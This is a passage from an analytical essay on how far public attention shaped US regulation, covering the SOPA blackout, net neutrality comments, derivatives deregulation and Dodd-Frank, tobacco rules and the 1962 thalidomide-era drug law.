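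The result was not all bad for the public. Ginsburg (1999) notes that the rules for online companies partly wrote existing court decisions into law. Those rules also let websites publish users' videos and comments without checking every item first, which many users came to value. The public benefited because one of the lobbies happened to want the same thing, but the most powerful lobbies disagreed with the public about digital locks.

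### The blackout of January 2012

By 2010 the copyright industries wanted the government to act against entire websites. A Senate bill that year failed to reach a vote. Its successors in 2011 were the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate and the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House. They would have let the government seek court orders to make internet providers block foreign piracy sites. The film and music industries, the US Chamber of Commerce and leading members of both parties supported the bills.

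Benkler and colleagues traced the opposition through 9,757 online articles and posts published between September 2010 and January 2012. They counted links between sites to see which sites other writers thought worth citing. The debate was small for more than a year. Only 30 sites and organisations took part in September 2010, mostly technology publications and campaign groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Over the whole period, Techdirt, a specialist site, received 337 links, compared with 78 for The New York Times.

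Busier sites repeatedly picked up points from less visible ones. Supporters of the bills often said piracy cost the American economy $58 billion a year, and newspapers repeated the figure. In January 2012 Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a detailed rebuttal. Few sites linked to it directly, but Techdirt wrote about it, and users of the discussion site Reddit shared Techdirt's article. The previous month, a single Reddit user had proposed a boycott of Go Daddy, a web address registrar that supported SOPA, and the company changed its position within about a day.

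Internet engineers won an important concession before most people had heard of the bills. They had warned since 2010 that blocking sites by tampering with the system that matches web addresses to computers would make the whole network less reliable. In mid-January 2012, the chief sponsors of both bills agreed to drop or postpone the provisions for that method.

On 18 January thousands of websites went dark in protest. More than 2,000 Wikipedia contributors had taken part in the decision to black out the encyclopedia for a day. Google kept working but linked to a petition, which Pew Research Center reports drew at least 4.5 million signatures. Benkler and colleagues write that several million people phoned or emailed Congress. The news organisation ProPublica had been tracking legislators' positions:

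| Position | Morning of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

Leaders in both chambers shelved the bills within days. Few legislators changed sides, although Benkler and colleagues call the shift a "major flip". The number of supporters fell by only 15, while the number with no known position fell by 97. The protest mainly swayed legislators who had never committed themselves, many of whom may have paid little attention to the bills before. It might have achieved much less against those who had already made up their minds. ProPublica also relied on readers to report changes, and opponents of the bills had more reason to do so.

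"Mass attention" also overstates the public's interest. In Pew Research Center's *Cruise Ship Accident, Election Top Public's Interest* (2012), a survey from the week of the blackout, only 7% of adults named the protests as the story they had followed most closely, compared with 26% for a shipwreck off Italy. Among adults under 30, 23% named the protests, about the same share as named the presidential election. A minority of the public was enough because its members wrote to Congress all at once and hardly anyone wrote in on the other side.

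The industry behind the bills may have been defeated by the public or by the technology industry. Google, Facebook and other technology companies had a lot to lose from the bills and could reach far more people than the campaigners. Benkler and colleagues lean towards crediting the public, because campaigners and specialist writers had developed the case against the bills, including the description of them as "internet censorship", long before the largest companies joined in late 2011. Wikipedia, whose blackout was the centre of the protest, is a charity with no advertising business to defend.

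But the trade association for consumer electronics firms had opposed the first bill within about two weeks, and venture capitalists organised against PIPA in June 2011. Links show which sites were publicly prominent but don't record private lobbying, as Benkler and colleagues acknowledge. They also say conditions were unusually favourable. The subject fascinated people who were good at using the internet, and the campaign only had to stop a bill. Wyden, by then a senator, could hold up the Senate bills on his own while opposition grew.

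The contrast with 1998 suggests that both explanations are partly right. The DMCA passed easily after the main industries had settled their differences, whereas SOPA set a rich new industry against an old one. No episode in this period pitted a mobilised public against a united industry, so we can't tell whether the protesters could have won alone. The technology companies probably couldn't have won so quickly without them, since the film studios had been better at ordinary lobbying for decades.

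Millions of people could respond to the bills without understanding how they worked. Many opened a website they trusted, learned that its operators considered the bills a threat, and used its link to contact Congress. The warning served as a cue, and its quality depended on the specialists who had spent a year reading the drafts.

The copyright industries also pursued enforcement that needed no vote. In July 2011, they agreed with five large internet providers on a system of warnings and penalties for customers suspected of piracy, which ran from 2013 to 2017. This was quiet politics on the same subject that drew the largest internet protest up to that time.

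### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful websites, or charge them for faster delivery. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered rules that might have allowed paid "fast lanes". The comedian John Oliver urged his viewers to object, and the FCC eventually received about 4 million comments, most in favour of strong rules. President Barack Obama backed such rules that November, and the FCC adopted them in February 2015 by three votes to two.

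The comments may have influenced Obama or the commissioners, but large online companies such as Netflix also wanted strong rules. After Donald Trump became president, the new FCC chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing them. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record, and repealed the rules in December 2017, again by three votes to two.

Most of those comments were fake. An investigation by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published in 2021, found that nearly 18 million were fraudulent (summarised in Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Broadband for America, a group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, had paid \$4.2 million for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them, about 50 cents each. The campaign's organisers wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

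Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America hired marketing companies to persuade people to comment by offering prizes such as gift cards. The companies instead attached real people's names to comments those people had never approved. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband firms knew directly about the fraud, though James criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay \$4.4 million.

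Many of the comments supporting the rules were also fake. A 19-year-old student in California used software to submit 7.7 million of them under invented names, and another 1.6 million came from a source that investigators never identified. That made about 9.3 million fake comments for the rules and 8.5 million against them, which left perhaps 4 million genuine ones. An official who looked only at the totals would have thought the country was fairly evenly split. But in a University of Maryland survey that December, 83% of respondents opposed the repeal after reading arguments from both sides.

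The fraud was already known when the FCC voted. Researchers had found signs of it, and Fortune (2017) reported that the commission was refusing to cooperate with New York's investigation. But the rules might have been repealed even without the fraudulent comments. Federal agencies have to consider the arguments in public comments, but they don't have to do what most commenters want. Public attention was high in both 2015 and 2017, and the broadband companies opposed the rules both times. The main change was in the commission's majority, which depends on who is president, and few people had voted for president because of net neutrality.

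It is hard to say whether the broadband industry had captured the FCC. The industry clearly wanted the repeal and worked for it, but Pai had voted against the rules in 2015 and may not have needed persuading. People also disagree about how much harm the repeal did. Supporters of the rules had more success in California, which passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. A federal appeals court let that law stand in 2022. The FCC restored the national rules in 2024, but another appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

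### Many users, few platforms

About half of American adults used the internet in 2000, and 96% did by 2024. By 2020, Google handled nearly 90% of searches in the United States, and Facebook, now called Meta, owned Instagram and WhatsApp as well as its original network. This suggests that even widespread experience with a technology may not teach people enough to keep it from serving a few companies.

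A company may have a large market share because people prefer its products, so the share alone doesn't prove that it has captured anything or even broken the law. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. Those payments came to more than \$26 billion in 2021. In 2025 another judge rejected the government's case against Meta, finding that it faced real competition from TikTok and YouTube. But a few companies clearly gained a lot of control over what people see online while almost everyone was using their products every day.

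Using those products taught people little about them. When the Pew Research Center quizzed American adults on digital topics in 2019, 59% knew that social media companies make most of their money from advertising, but only 29% knew that Facebook owned Instagram and WhatsApp. Forty-five percent knew what net neutrality meant, even after years of argument and two rounds of mass public comments.

People often don't notice how a platform works even while using it. In 2015 the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami and her colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know that the site selected which of their friends' posts to show them. Some had assumed that friends whose posts never appeared had lost interest in them. The researchers then showed the participants what Facebook had left out. Many were upset at first, but by the end they were about as satisfied with the site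 as before, and they used it more actively. The group was small and not representative, but the study suggests that learning how a platform works doesn't necessarily make people want to leave it or change its rules.

The rise of the platforms is therefore strong evidence that familiarity is not enough, but weaker evidence against the value of real understanding, which most users never had. But even a well-informed user had little power alone. Someone who knew exactly how Facebook made its money couldn't take her friends with her to a rival site, and her leaving would have made no difference to the company.

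Regulators had more power over how the market developed. In April 2012, less than three months after the blackout, Facebook announced it would buy Instagram for \$1 billion. The Federal Trade Commission could have sued to stop the purchase, but in August it voted 5–0 to close its investigation. Millions of people had just contacted Congress about the future of the internet, but there was no comparable campaign about this decision.

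## Financial derivatives

In 2000, Congress decided to leave over-the-counter derivatives, a type of private financial contract, almost unregulated. Hardly any Americans had ever signed one, and few could have said what one was. Eight years later, some of these contracts helped turn a collapse in American house prices into a worldwide banking crisis, which briefly made derivatives famous. Derivatives therefore allow a comparison between the rules Congress made when the public was paying almost no attention and those it made when much of the country was furious.

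### How the contracts work

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of wheat. Traders buy and sell some derivatives on exchanges, where anyone can see the prices. Over-the-counter derivatives are private deals, usually between a large bank and a company, a fund or another bank.

The most common kind of derivative is the interest rate swap. Suppose a company has borrowed \$100 million at a rate that changes every year and would prefer a fixed cost. It agrees to pay a bank 5% of \$100 million each year, and the bank agrees to pay it the changing rate on the same amount. If that rate is 6%, the bank owes the company a net \$1 million for the year. The company and the bank never exchange the \$100 million itself, which is called the contract's "notional" amount. People usually describe the size of the market by its total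 notional amount, which greatly overstates the money at risk. In 1997 government auditors put the value of such contracts at about 3% of their notional amount.

A credit default swap works more like insurance. Suppose a pension fund owns \$10 million of a carmaker's bonds. It pays a seller 1% a year, or \$100,000, for five years of protection. If the carmaker defaults and the bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the fund for its \$6 million loss. But the buyer of a swap doesn't have to own the bonds. If ten hedge funds that own none of them buy the same contract, sellers owe another \$60 million.

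A seller can get into trouble even if nobody defaults. Suppose that after a year the carmaker looks weaker, and new buyers are paying 5% for the same protection. The pension fund's old contract now saves it \$400,000 a year for four years, or up to \$1.6 million in total. Many contracts let the buyer immediately demand roughly that much from the seller as collateral. In September 2008, the insurer American International Group (AIG) could not meet demands like these. The former regulator Brooksley Born (2011) recounts in *Deregulation* that AIG had sold swaps on \$79 billion of risky mortgage securities without setting aside reserves, because it believed it would never have to pay. The government eventually committed more than \$180 billion to rescuing it.

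Few outsiders had a reason to follow derivatives. Dealers sold the contracts to professionals, and no exchange published the prices. Much of the danger came from how thousands of contracts tied firms together, which nobody could learn by reading a single contract.

### Brooksley Born's questions

Until the early 1990s, federal law required most derivatives to trade on exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency whose work had centered on farm products. In 1993 the CFTC exempted many private contracts, as long as the parties were sophisticated and had negotiated the terms individually. By the middle of the decade, however, dealers were using standard master agreements. Michael Greenberger, a former CFTC official quoted in Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, later testified that many swaps had become so alike that they could have traded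 electronically, like futures. There had also been large losses. Orange County, California, went bankrupt in 1994 after losing more than \$1.5 billion on investments that included derivatives.

Born became chair of the CFTC in 1996. In April 1998 she told the heads of the other financial agencies that she wanted to ask the public whether the exemptions still made sense. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes an unknown official's handwritten notes of the meeting. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the "financial community" was "petrified", and threatened to announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, worried that the business would move to London. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), thought it would be "problematic" for Born to act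 without the other agencies.

She went ahead on 7 May with the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998). In it, the agency asked who should be allowed to trade the contracts, whether dealers should register and hold capital, and what they should have to report. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that any new restriction would apply only to future deals. Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt replied the same day in a Treasury Department statement (1998) that they had "grave concerns".

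Their main argument was about legal certainty, and it had some merit. The law required futures to trade on an exchange. If swaps were legally futures, a private swap that fell outside the exemptions might be void, and a party that lost money on it might refuse to pay. The SEC told Congress that the CFTC could regulate swaps only by concluding that they were futures or commodity options. In its testimony, the Treasury Department complained of a "shadow of regulatory uncertainty" over a thriving market.

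But Born's agency had left every existing exemption in place. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, pointed out in an internal email that, by the Treasury's reasoning, officials "could never discuss possible regulation of any market", in case the discussion itself frightened traders. She thought the Treasury sounded as though it wanted to protect traders from regulation unless it could offer a better justification.

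In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to defaulting on derivatives with a notional amount of \$1.25 trillion. It had less than \$5 billion in capital, so a loss of 0.4% of the notional amount would have wiped it out. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that the fund's failure would endanger the financial system, and persuaded 14 of the firms that had traded with it to put up \$3.6 billion.

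Even after the near-collapse, Congress used a spending bill in October to bar the CFTC from acting on derivatives for six months, and Born left the government the following June. In November 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, recommended excluding many financial derivatives from the CFTC's oversight. The chairman of a Senate committee described the findings as unanimous at a hearing. Congress largely adopted the recommendations in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which it passed in December 2000 as part of another spending bill. The Act also overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to the contracts.

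The Act probably mattered less for how fast the over-the-counter derivatives market grew than for preventing regulators from limiting the risks in it. The worldwide notional amount of these derivatives rose from \$95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to \$672.6 trillion in June 2008, or about 30% a year. But the CFTC's figures for interest rate and currency contracts imply faster growth before the Act, about 45% a year between the end of 1994 and mid-1997. Under today's stricter rules, the notional amount still rose by 20.7% in 2025, according to *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) from ISDA, the dealers' trade association.

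People disagree about how much those risks contributed to the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, called the Act a key turning point on the way to the crisis. Born was a member of the commission, so she helped to judge a dispute she had been part of. Hennessey and two other members argued in *Dissenting Statement* (2011) that derivatives unrelated to credit had not contributed in any meaningful way. Credit default swaps made up less than a tenth of the market by notional amount in mid-2008, so most of the contracts Born had asked about may have done little harm, although the credit default swaps that AIG had sold did a great deal.

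### What the public could have known

The notes of the April 1998 meeting and Rosen's emails stayed secret in government files until long after the crisis. The contracts were even harder to see. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*, some traders liked this secrecy because they could take large speculative positions without anyone knowing. Regulators often lacked information too. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts had created.

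But the dispute over who should regulate the market took place largely in public. Congress's auditors had warned in 1994 that derivatives could endanger the financial system. Anyone could read Born's questions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and her opponents' reply on the day it came out. She argued against the Treasury's proposal before a Senate committee in July 1998 (Born, 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*). The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management was front-page news. A voter could therefore have learned, without understanding how swaps work, that the regulators disagreed and that the dealers wanted Born to lose.

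The secret records mainly add evidence about motives. According to the meeting notes, Rubin said he disagreed only with how the CFTC was acting, not with the substance. If he had said so publicly, legislators would have had more reason to take Born's questions seriously. More information about individual firms' positions might have mattered even more, but no federal agency was collecting it for the whole market.

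### Expert agreement, money and lack of interest

Agreement among senior officials probably did the most to defeat Born. She raised the kind of fire alarm that McCubbins and Schwartz described, but three more powerful officials told Congress it was false, and few legislators could judge for themselves. Greenspan in particular had enormous prestige, and he had argued for years that firms trading with one another would police the risks better than the government could. The 1998 crisis at Long-Term Capital Management tested this view, but private firms paid for the rescue and no household lost its savings, so people could see it as proof that the system worked.

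Industry may have helped to form that agreement through the cultural capture that James Kwak described, and the derivatives dispute fits parts of his account well. Rubin had spent most of his career at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and he later earned more than \$115 million at Citigroup. His warning that the financial community was petrified suggests he was thinking about its reactions. Born ran a minor agency, while Time magazine put Rubin, Greenspan and Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, on its cover in 1999 as "The Committee to Save the World".

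Other facts fit less well. Greenspan's dislike of regulation came from general economic beliefs he had held for decades. Born had also spent years among financial clients, as a lawyer who headed a derivatives practice, and she came to the opposite conclusion. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and Derivatives*, Vincent Reinhart, a former Federal Reserve official, admits that he and other regulators failed to appreciate how complex the new instruments were, a kind of mistake officials can make without any industry influence.

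The inquiry found that the financial sector spent \$2.7 billion on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2008, but that figure covers every financial subject, and most of the spending came after Congress had passed the 2000 Act. Accounts from people involved are more useful. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Deregulation Redux* reports Levitt's testimony that whenever the SEC considered a new rule, lobbyists complained to members of Congress, who then harassed the agency. Rubin told the inquiry that he had not opposed regulating derivatives but that the industry's resistance was insurmountable. He had an obvious reason to say so after the crisis, and his explanation doesn't account for why his department sought a law against Born's agency when it could have done nothing.

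Because the public was indifferent, no legislator risked losing votes by backing the Treasury, so none had a reason to find out whether Born was right. But indifference does not explain why the officials opposed her. If Rubin and Greenspan had supported Born, she might have got her rules with just as little public attention.

More public attention might not have helped her either. Most voters would have needed a cue about whom to trust, and in 1998 Greenspan was the most trusted economic official in the country. People who followed the dispute closely enough to learn his view but not to evaluate it would probably have sided with him.

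### A law passed in anger

Ten years later the government was rescuing banks with a fund of up to \$700 billion while millions of people lost their homes. News that rescued firms were paying large bonuses made people angrier. In July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which covered most of the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* explains the law's section on derivatives. Many swaps now had to go through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral from both. Dealers had to hold capital, trade cleared swaps on exchanges or similar platforms, and report every deal to a central database. Companies that used derivatives only to protect their ordinary business got exceptions.

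Born had asked about nearly all of these measures in 1998, and Congress adopted them 12 years later. There was little sign that voters had learned much about swaps in the meantime, but many knew that banks had gambled, lost and received public money, and that was enough to make opposing reform politically dangerous.

*Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, by the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, shows what public anger could and couldn't do in another part of the Act, the Volcker Rule. Named after the former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, the rule stops banks from trading with their own money for short-term profit and limits their investments in hedge funds. Obama's advisers resisted it at first. Obama endorsed it on 21 January 2010, two days after the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and most observers thought the defeat had prompted him.

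But the bill then needed Brown's vote, and he reportedly used it to protect financial firms in his state. One concession he won lets banks invest up to 3% of their core capital in hedge funds and private equity funds. So his election pushed the White House towards a tougher law but also gave the industry a way to soften it. Even at the height of public anger, in May 2010, the Senate voted 61 to 33 against a proposal that would have forced some of the largest banks to shrink, with 27 Democrats among the opponents.

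### Writing the Volcker Rule

Congress left five agencies to work out what the Volcker Rule meant. Suppose a bank buys \$10 million of bonds from a pension fund and sells them a week later for \$10.1 million. The trade is legal if the bank bought the bonds to serve its customer, but banned if it bought them because it expected the price to rise. The two trades can look identical in the bank's records, so the way the agencies defined the difference largely determined which trades banks could make.

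In late 2010 a council of regulators asked for comments and received about 8,000 letters, an unusually large number for a technical financial rule. Krawiec and her assistants found that 7,316, or 91%, were versions of a single form letter that three campaign groups had given their members. Another 515 private citizens wrote their own letters, which averaged 86 words. One consisted only of the word "regulate". Many of these citizens wanted bankers jailed, but hardly any suggested how to define a banned trade. The main securities trade association sent 19,500 words of legal and economic argument.

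Krawiec also counted who met the agencies between July 2010, when the Act became law, and October 2011, when regulators published a draft rule.

| Who met the agencies about the Volcker Rule | Number of contacts |
|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 |
| Industry trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 |
| Public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 |
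| Volcker, the rule's two Senate sponsors and their staffs | 12 |

The first three groups account for 93.1% of the total. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27 contacts, while everyone likely to argue the other side had 31 combined. The figures count each organisation at a meeting separately, so there were fewer conversations than contacts. Representatives of 27 financial institutions attended one meeting together, for example. But the campaign groups' contacts were also mostly group meetings, whereas the head of Goldman Sachs met the SEC's chair without any other firm present.

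Krawiec measured access rather than influence and does not claim that the meetings changed the rule. Her most worrying finding may be how united the industry was. Hedge funds asked the agencies to read the ban narrowly, even though they compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed a strict one. They did so partly because they wanted banks to keep investing in them. Technology companies had been a powerful ally to opponents of the piracy bills in 2012, but no rival industry gave critics of the banks similar help.

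The draft rule drew about 16,000 more letters. Fortune's *Volcker Rule comments* (2012) reprinted one of the form letters, whose signers asked for "swift, automatic penalties" and few exemptions. By contrast, seven members of Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests, sent a 325-page letter on the loopholes they saw in the draft (Antilla 2012). In Truthout's *An Interview With Occupy the SEC About Their Volcker Rule Comment Letter*, one of the writers guessed that a slight majority of the group worked or had worked in finance. The agencies cited the letter many times in the final rule, published in December 2013, but did not always follow its advice.

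A few unpaid people could therefore get officials to engage with them on technical questions, but most of these people already had the same knowledge as the industry's staff. Thousands of form letters could only show the agencies that people cared. The letters may still have been worth sending, because agencies also pay attention to Congress. Krawiec cites research by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee, who found that interest groups had less influence on rules that Congress watched more closely.

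Another scandal helped tighten the Volcker Rule. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about \$6 billion on credit derivatives that it had described as protection against losses elsewhere in the bank. The final rule was stricter than the draft and required banks to tie such trades to specific, identifiable risks. Renewed attention could thus still affect a regulatory detail if that detail became news.

Most details of the Dodd-Frank financial reform never drew public attention. Congress had held a few votes over several months, and reporters could explain each in a sentence, but the agencies then had to write hundreds of rules over several years. Common Dreams' *Why Lobbyists Win* (2013), an opinion article, reports that after nearly three years they had finished only 38% of the 398 rules that Dodd-Frank required. Some of the delay came from the difficulty of the work and from tight budgets, but it still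 helped the banks, because they can pay lawyers to track a rule long after voters' anger about a bailout has faded or shifted to something else.

### The repeal of the push-out rule

The swaps "push-out" rule in Dodd-Frank did not last long enough to take full effect. It required banks with federal deposit insurance to move some of their derivatives business into separate companies with their own capital. Senator Blanche Lincoln had first proposed moving nearly all swap dealing out of insured banks, but the final law let them keep interest rate swaps, currency swaps and some credit default swaps. Regulators later gave the large banks until July 2015 to move the rest.

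The banks wanted the rest of the rule repealed. In 2013 The New York Times reported that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to repeal most of it reflected recommendations from Citigroup. The House passed that bill, but the Senate never voted on it. In December 2014 congressional negotiators put the repeal into a \$1.1 trillion spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the repeal in widely covered speeches, but the spending bill passed the House by 219 votes to 206 and the Senate by 56 to 40. After that, the rule applied only to swaps based on certain packages of loans and similar assets.

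By Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence of intent and action is unusually good here, because reporters could compare the bank's draft with the bill. It is less clear that the repeal harmed the public. In 2010 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and Sheila Bair, then head of the agency that insures deposits, criticised the original proposal because they feared it would push risky trading into firms that regulators watched less closely. Warren answered that taxpayers should not back the trading at all. Most of the derivatives title also survived, including the requirements for clearing and reporting.

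The method of repeal matters more than this one rule. Congress had also used spending bills to stop Born in 1998 and to deregulate derivatives in 2000. Some of the public noticed the 2014 repeal, but that made little difference because legislators could not vote against it without voting against funding most of the government. Supporters of the repeal could also tell angry constituents that they had voted to keep the government open.

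### Would financial literacy have helped?

Governments and banks have long paid for courses in personal finance, but few studies have tested whether people who understand money also demand better financial regulation. Researchers usually measure financial literacy with questions about compound interest, inflation and whether a single company's shares are riskier than a fund. Someone could answer all of them correctly and manage her savings sensibly without having heard of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

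The closest evidence concerns pensions. The economists Elsa Fornero and Anna Lo Prete found that governments lost fewer votes after a pension reform in countries with higher financial literacy. Literacy may therefore affect how people judge economic policy, though the countries differed in many other ways. Accepting a cut in one's own pension is also quite different from demanding tighter control of banks.

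Financial education could even weaken that demand. The legal scholar Lauren Willis argued in 2008 that it encourages people to blame themselves for bad decisions about products that are too complicated for most buyers to judge. If she is right, people who took a course on mortgages and later lost their home might regret not reading the contract more carefully, instead of asking why regulators had allowed the loan.

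## Tobacco, drug safety and a comparison of all five cases

Nuclear energy, the early internet and financial derivatives are famous partly because each led to a public fight that somebody clearly won or lost. Historians would have much less to study in an industry that quietly kept the rules it wanted for fifty years. Famous cases can therefore make public pressure look more effective than it usually is.

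Crises make causes even harder to separate, because they inform and alarm people at the same time. The 2008 crash also embarrassed the officials who had opposed regulation, so it is hard to say what produced the 2010 law.

The tobacco and drug safety cases show that public knowledge doesn't always lead to reform and isn't always needed for it. Most Americans knew that cigarettes were harmful decades before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate them, whereas few knew anything about drug testing in 1962, when Congress passed a strict law within months of a scandal. Like the other three cases, these two aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often knowledge leads to reform.

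### What people knew about cigarettes

In January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. *Trends in Public Beliefs, Attitudes, and Opinions About Smoking*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, collects most of the polls below. The 1949 figure comes from a Gallup poll.

| Year | Smoking is harmful | Smoking causes lung cancer |
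|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 60% | – |
| 1954 | – | 41% |
| 1957 | – | 50% |
| 1964 | 81% | 66% |
| 1966 | 85% | 66% |
| 1970–71 | 87% | 71% |
| 1975–77 | 90% | 81% |
| 1986 | – | 92% |

The questions varied from poll to poll, and Gallup thinks people in 1949 had a milder harm in mind. Even so, by the end of 1964 most adults believed that cigarettes caused a deadly disease. The FDA gained authority over tobacco in 2009.

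Many of these people did not want strict rules. In 1964, when about four in ten adults smoked, only 36% of adults wanted to end cigarette advertising and 30% wanted much higher taxes. Warning labels were more popular. Marshall (2014), in *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*, reports that support for labels on packets rose from 60% in autumn 1964 to 75% in spring 1966.

### How the industry held off regulation

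The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already issued a rule in June 1964 requiring every packet and advertisement to say that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Earle Clements, a former senator close to President Lyndon Johnson, was lobbying for the industry. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, he told the six largest manufacturers that they could not avoid a label but would get a milder one from Congress than from the FTC.

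He was right. The 1965 law required packets to say only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". It forbade any other health warning on packets and blocked warnings in advertisements for several years. Marshall counts the law as a case where policy matched public opinion. People got the label they wanted, but few can have known that it came with protection for the companies.

Bailey (2004), in *From "Informed Choice" to "Social Hygiene"*, notes that the tobacco industry's supporters chaired a third of House committees and a quarter of Senate committees. The industry's opponents were poorly organised. The American Medical Association, which might have been the most credible of them, refused to endorse the Surgeon General's report because it wanted the votes of legislators from tobacco states to defeat Medicare, the proposed health insurance programme for older people.

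Many campaigners also expected information to make regulation unnecessary. The president of the American Cancer Society told Congress in 1964 that the society opposed prohibition and relied on persuasion and education. Persuasion worked to some extent. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ordered broadcasters to give free time to anti-smoking messages, about one for every three cigarette advertisements, and cigarette consumption per person fell by about 7% over the next three years. The companies then accepted a ban on broadcast advertising, which also ended the free messages.

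But public knowledge could also help the companies. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, point out that the labels gave manufacturers a defence when sick smokers sued them, because the smokers had bought cigarettes after reading the warning. Lauren Willis's objection to financial education also applies here: telling people about a danger can shift the blame for it onto them.

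Congress meanwhile kept tobacco out of its new safety laws, including those on consumer products and toxic chemicals. According to the US Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), a judge ruled in the 1970s that an older law let the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulate cigarettes, but Congress removed that power in 1976, before the commission could use it. The FDA claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, but the court ruled in the same case, by five votes to four, that Congress had never intended the agency to have it. Marshall cites a poll in which 69% of Americans favoured FDA regulation and 25% opposed it.

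Lawsuits eventually changed the industry's calculations. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states \$206 billion over 25 years, as *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts. Philip Morris, the market leader, decided it could accept FDA regulation, and health groups negotiated a bill with it. The 2009 Act lets the FDA set standards for cigarettes but not ban them or require the removal of all their nicotine. New products generally need the agency's approval, but those on sale by February 2007 are exempt.

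Glantz and colleagues fear that the Act will protect Philip Morris's position. They are hardly neutral, since one of them, Eubanks, had led the government's racketeering case against the industry. But a market leader that supports hurdles for new products behaves much as George Stigler's theory predicts.

Public opinion may still have had some effect. Marshall matched 59 federal tobacco proposals with national polls and found that 56% of those with majority support succeeded, compared with 19% of those that a majority opposed. Proposals with more than 80% support succeeded no more often than those with between 51% and 80%. Results also varied by venue, with federal agencies backing 86% of the proposals they dealt with, the courts 63% and Congress 50%. These figures probably overstate the public's influence, because Marshall counts partial measures as successes. For example, a tax rise of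 15 cents a packet counts as agreeing with a poll about a rise of 43 cents.

### The drug law of 1962

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, mainly because he thought patients were paying too much and advertisements were misleading them. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and allowed them to start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kefauver drafted a bill to change this, but by June 1962 a Senate committee had removed many of its strongest provisions.

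Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist at the FDA, had been reviewing an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence that the drug was safe. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, investigated the outbreak. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* says that Kefauver learned of the drug's effects through Taussig's work, and that Taussig believed the American system would have approved it.

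Kefauver's staff took Kelsey's story to The Washington Post, which published it on 15 July 1962. Congress then restored much of the bill's strength and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

The public outcry helped the bill advance but did not determine its contents. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old safety rules, and nobody doubted that it worked as a sedative. The requirement to prove effectiveness became law because Kefauver already had a bill ready when people became alarmed. His main proposal for lowering prices had little to do with birth defects, and it did not become law.

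Other countries are a rough check on whether the disaster alone was enough. EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* notes that West Germany and Britain also reformed their drug laws. Both had far more affected children than the United States, but Britain didn't pass its main law until 1968 and West Germany until 1976. West Germany had passed its first national drug law only in 1961, so its legislators may have been slow to start again. Still, the speed of reform did not depend on the size of the disaster.

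A strict law may not be a good one. The economist Sam Peltzman, who later revised Stigler's theory, estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs without keeping out many useless ones. New drugs also became rarer in Britain over the same period, so the law was probably not the only cause of the decline.

### The cases side by side

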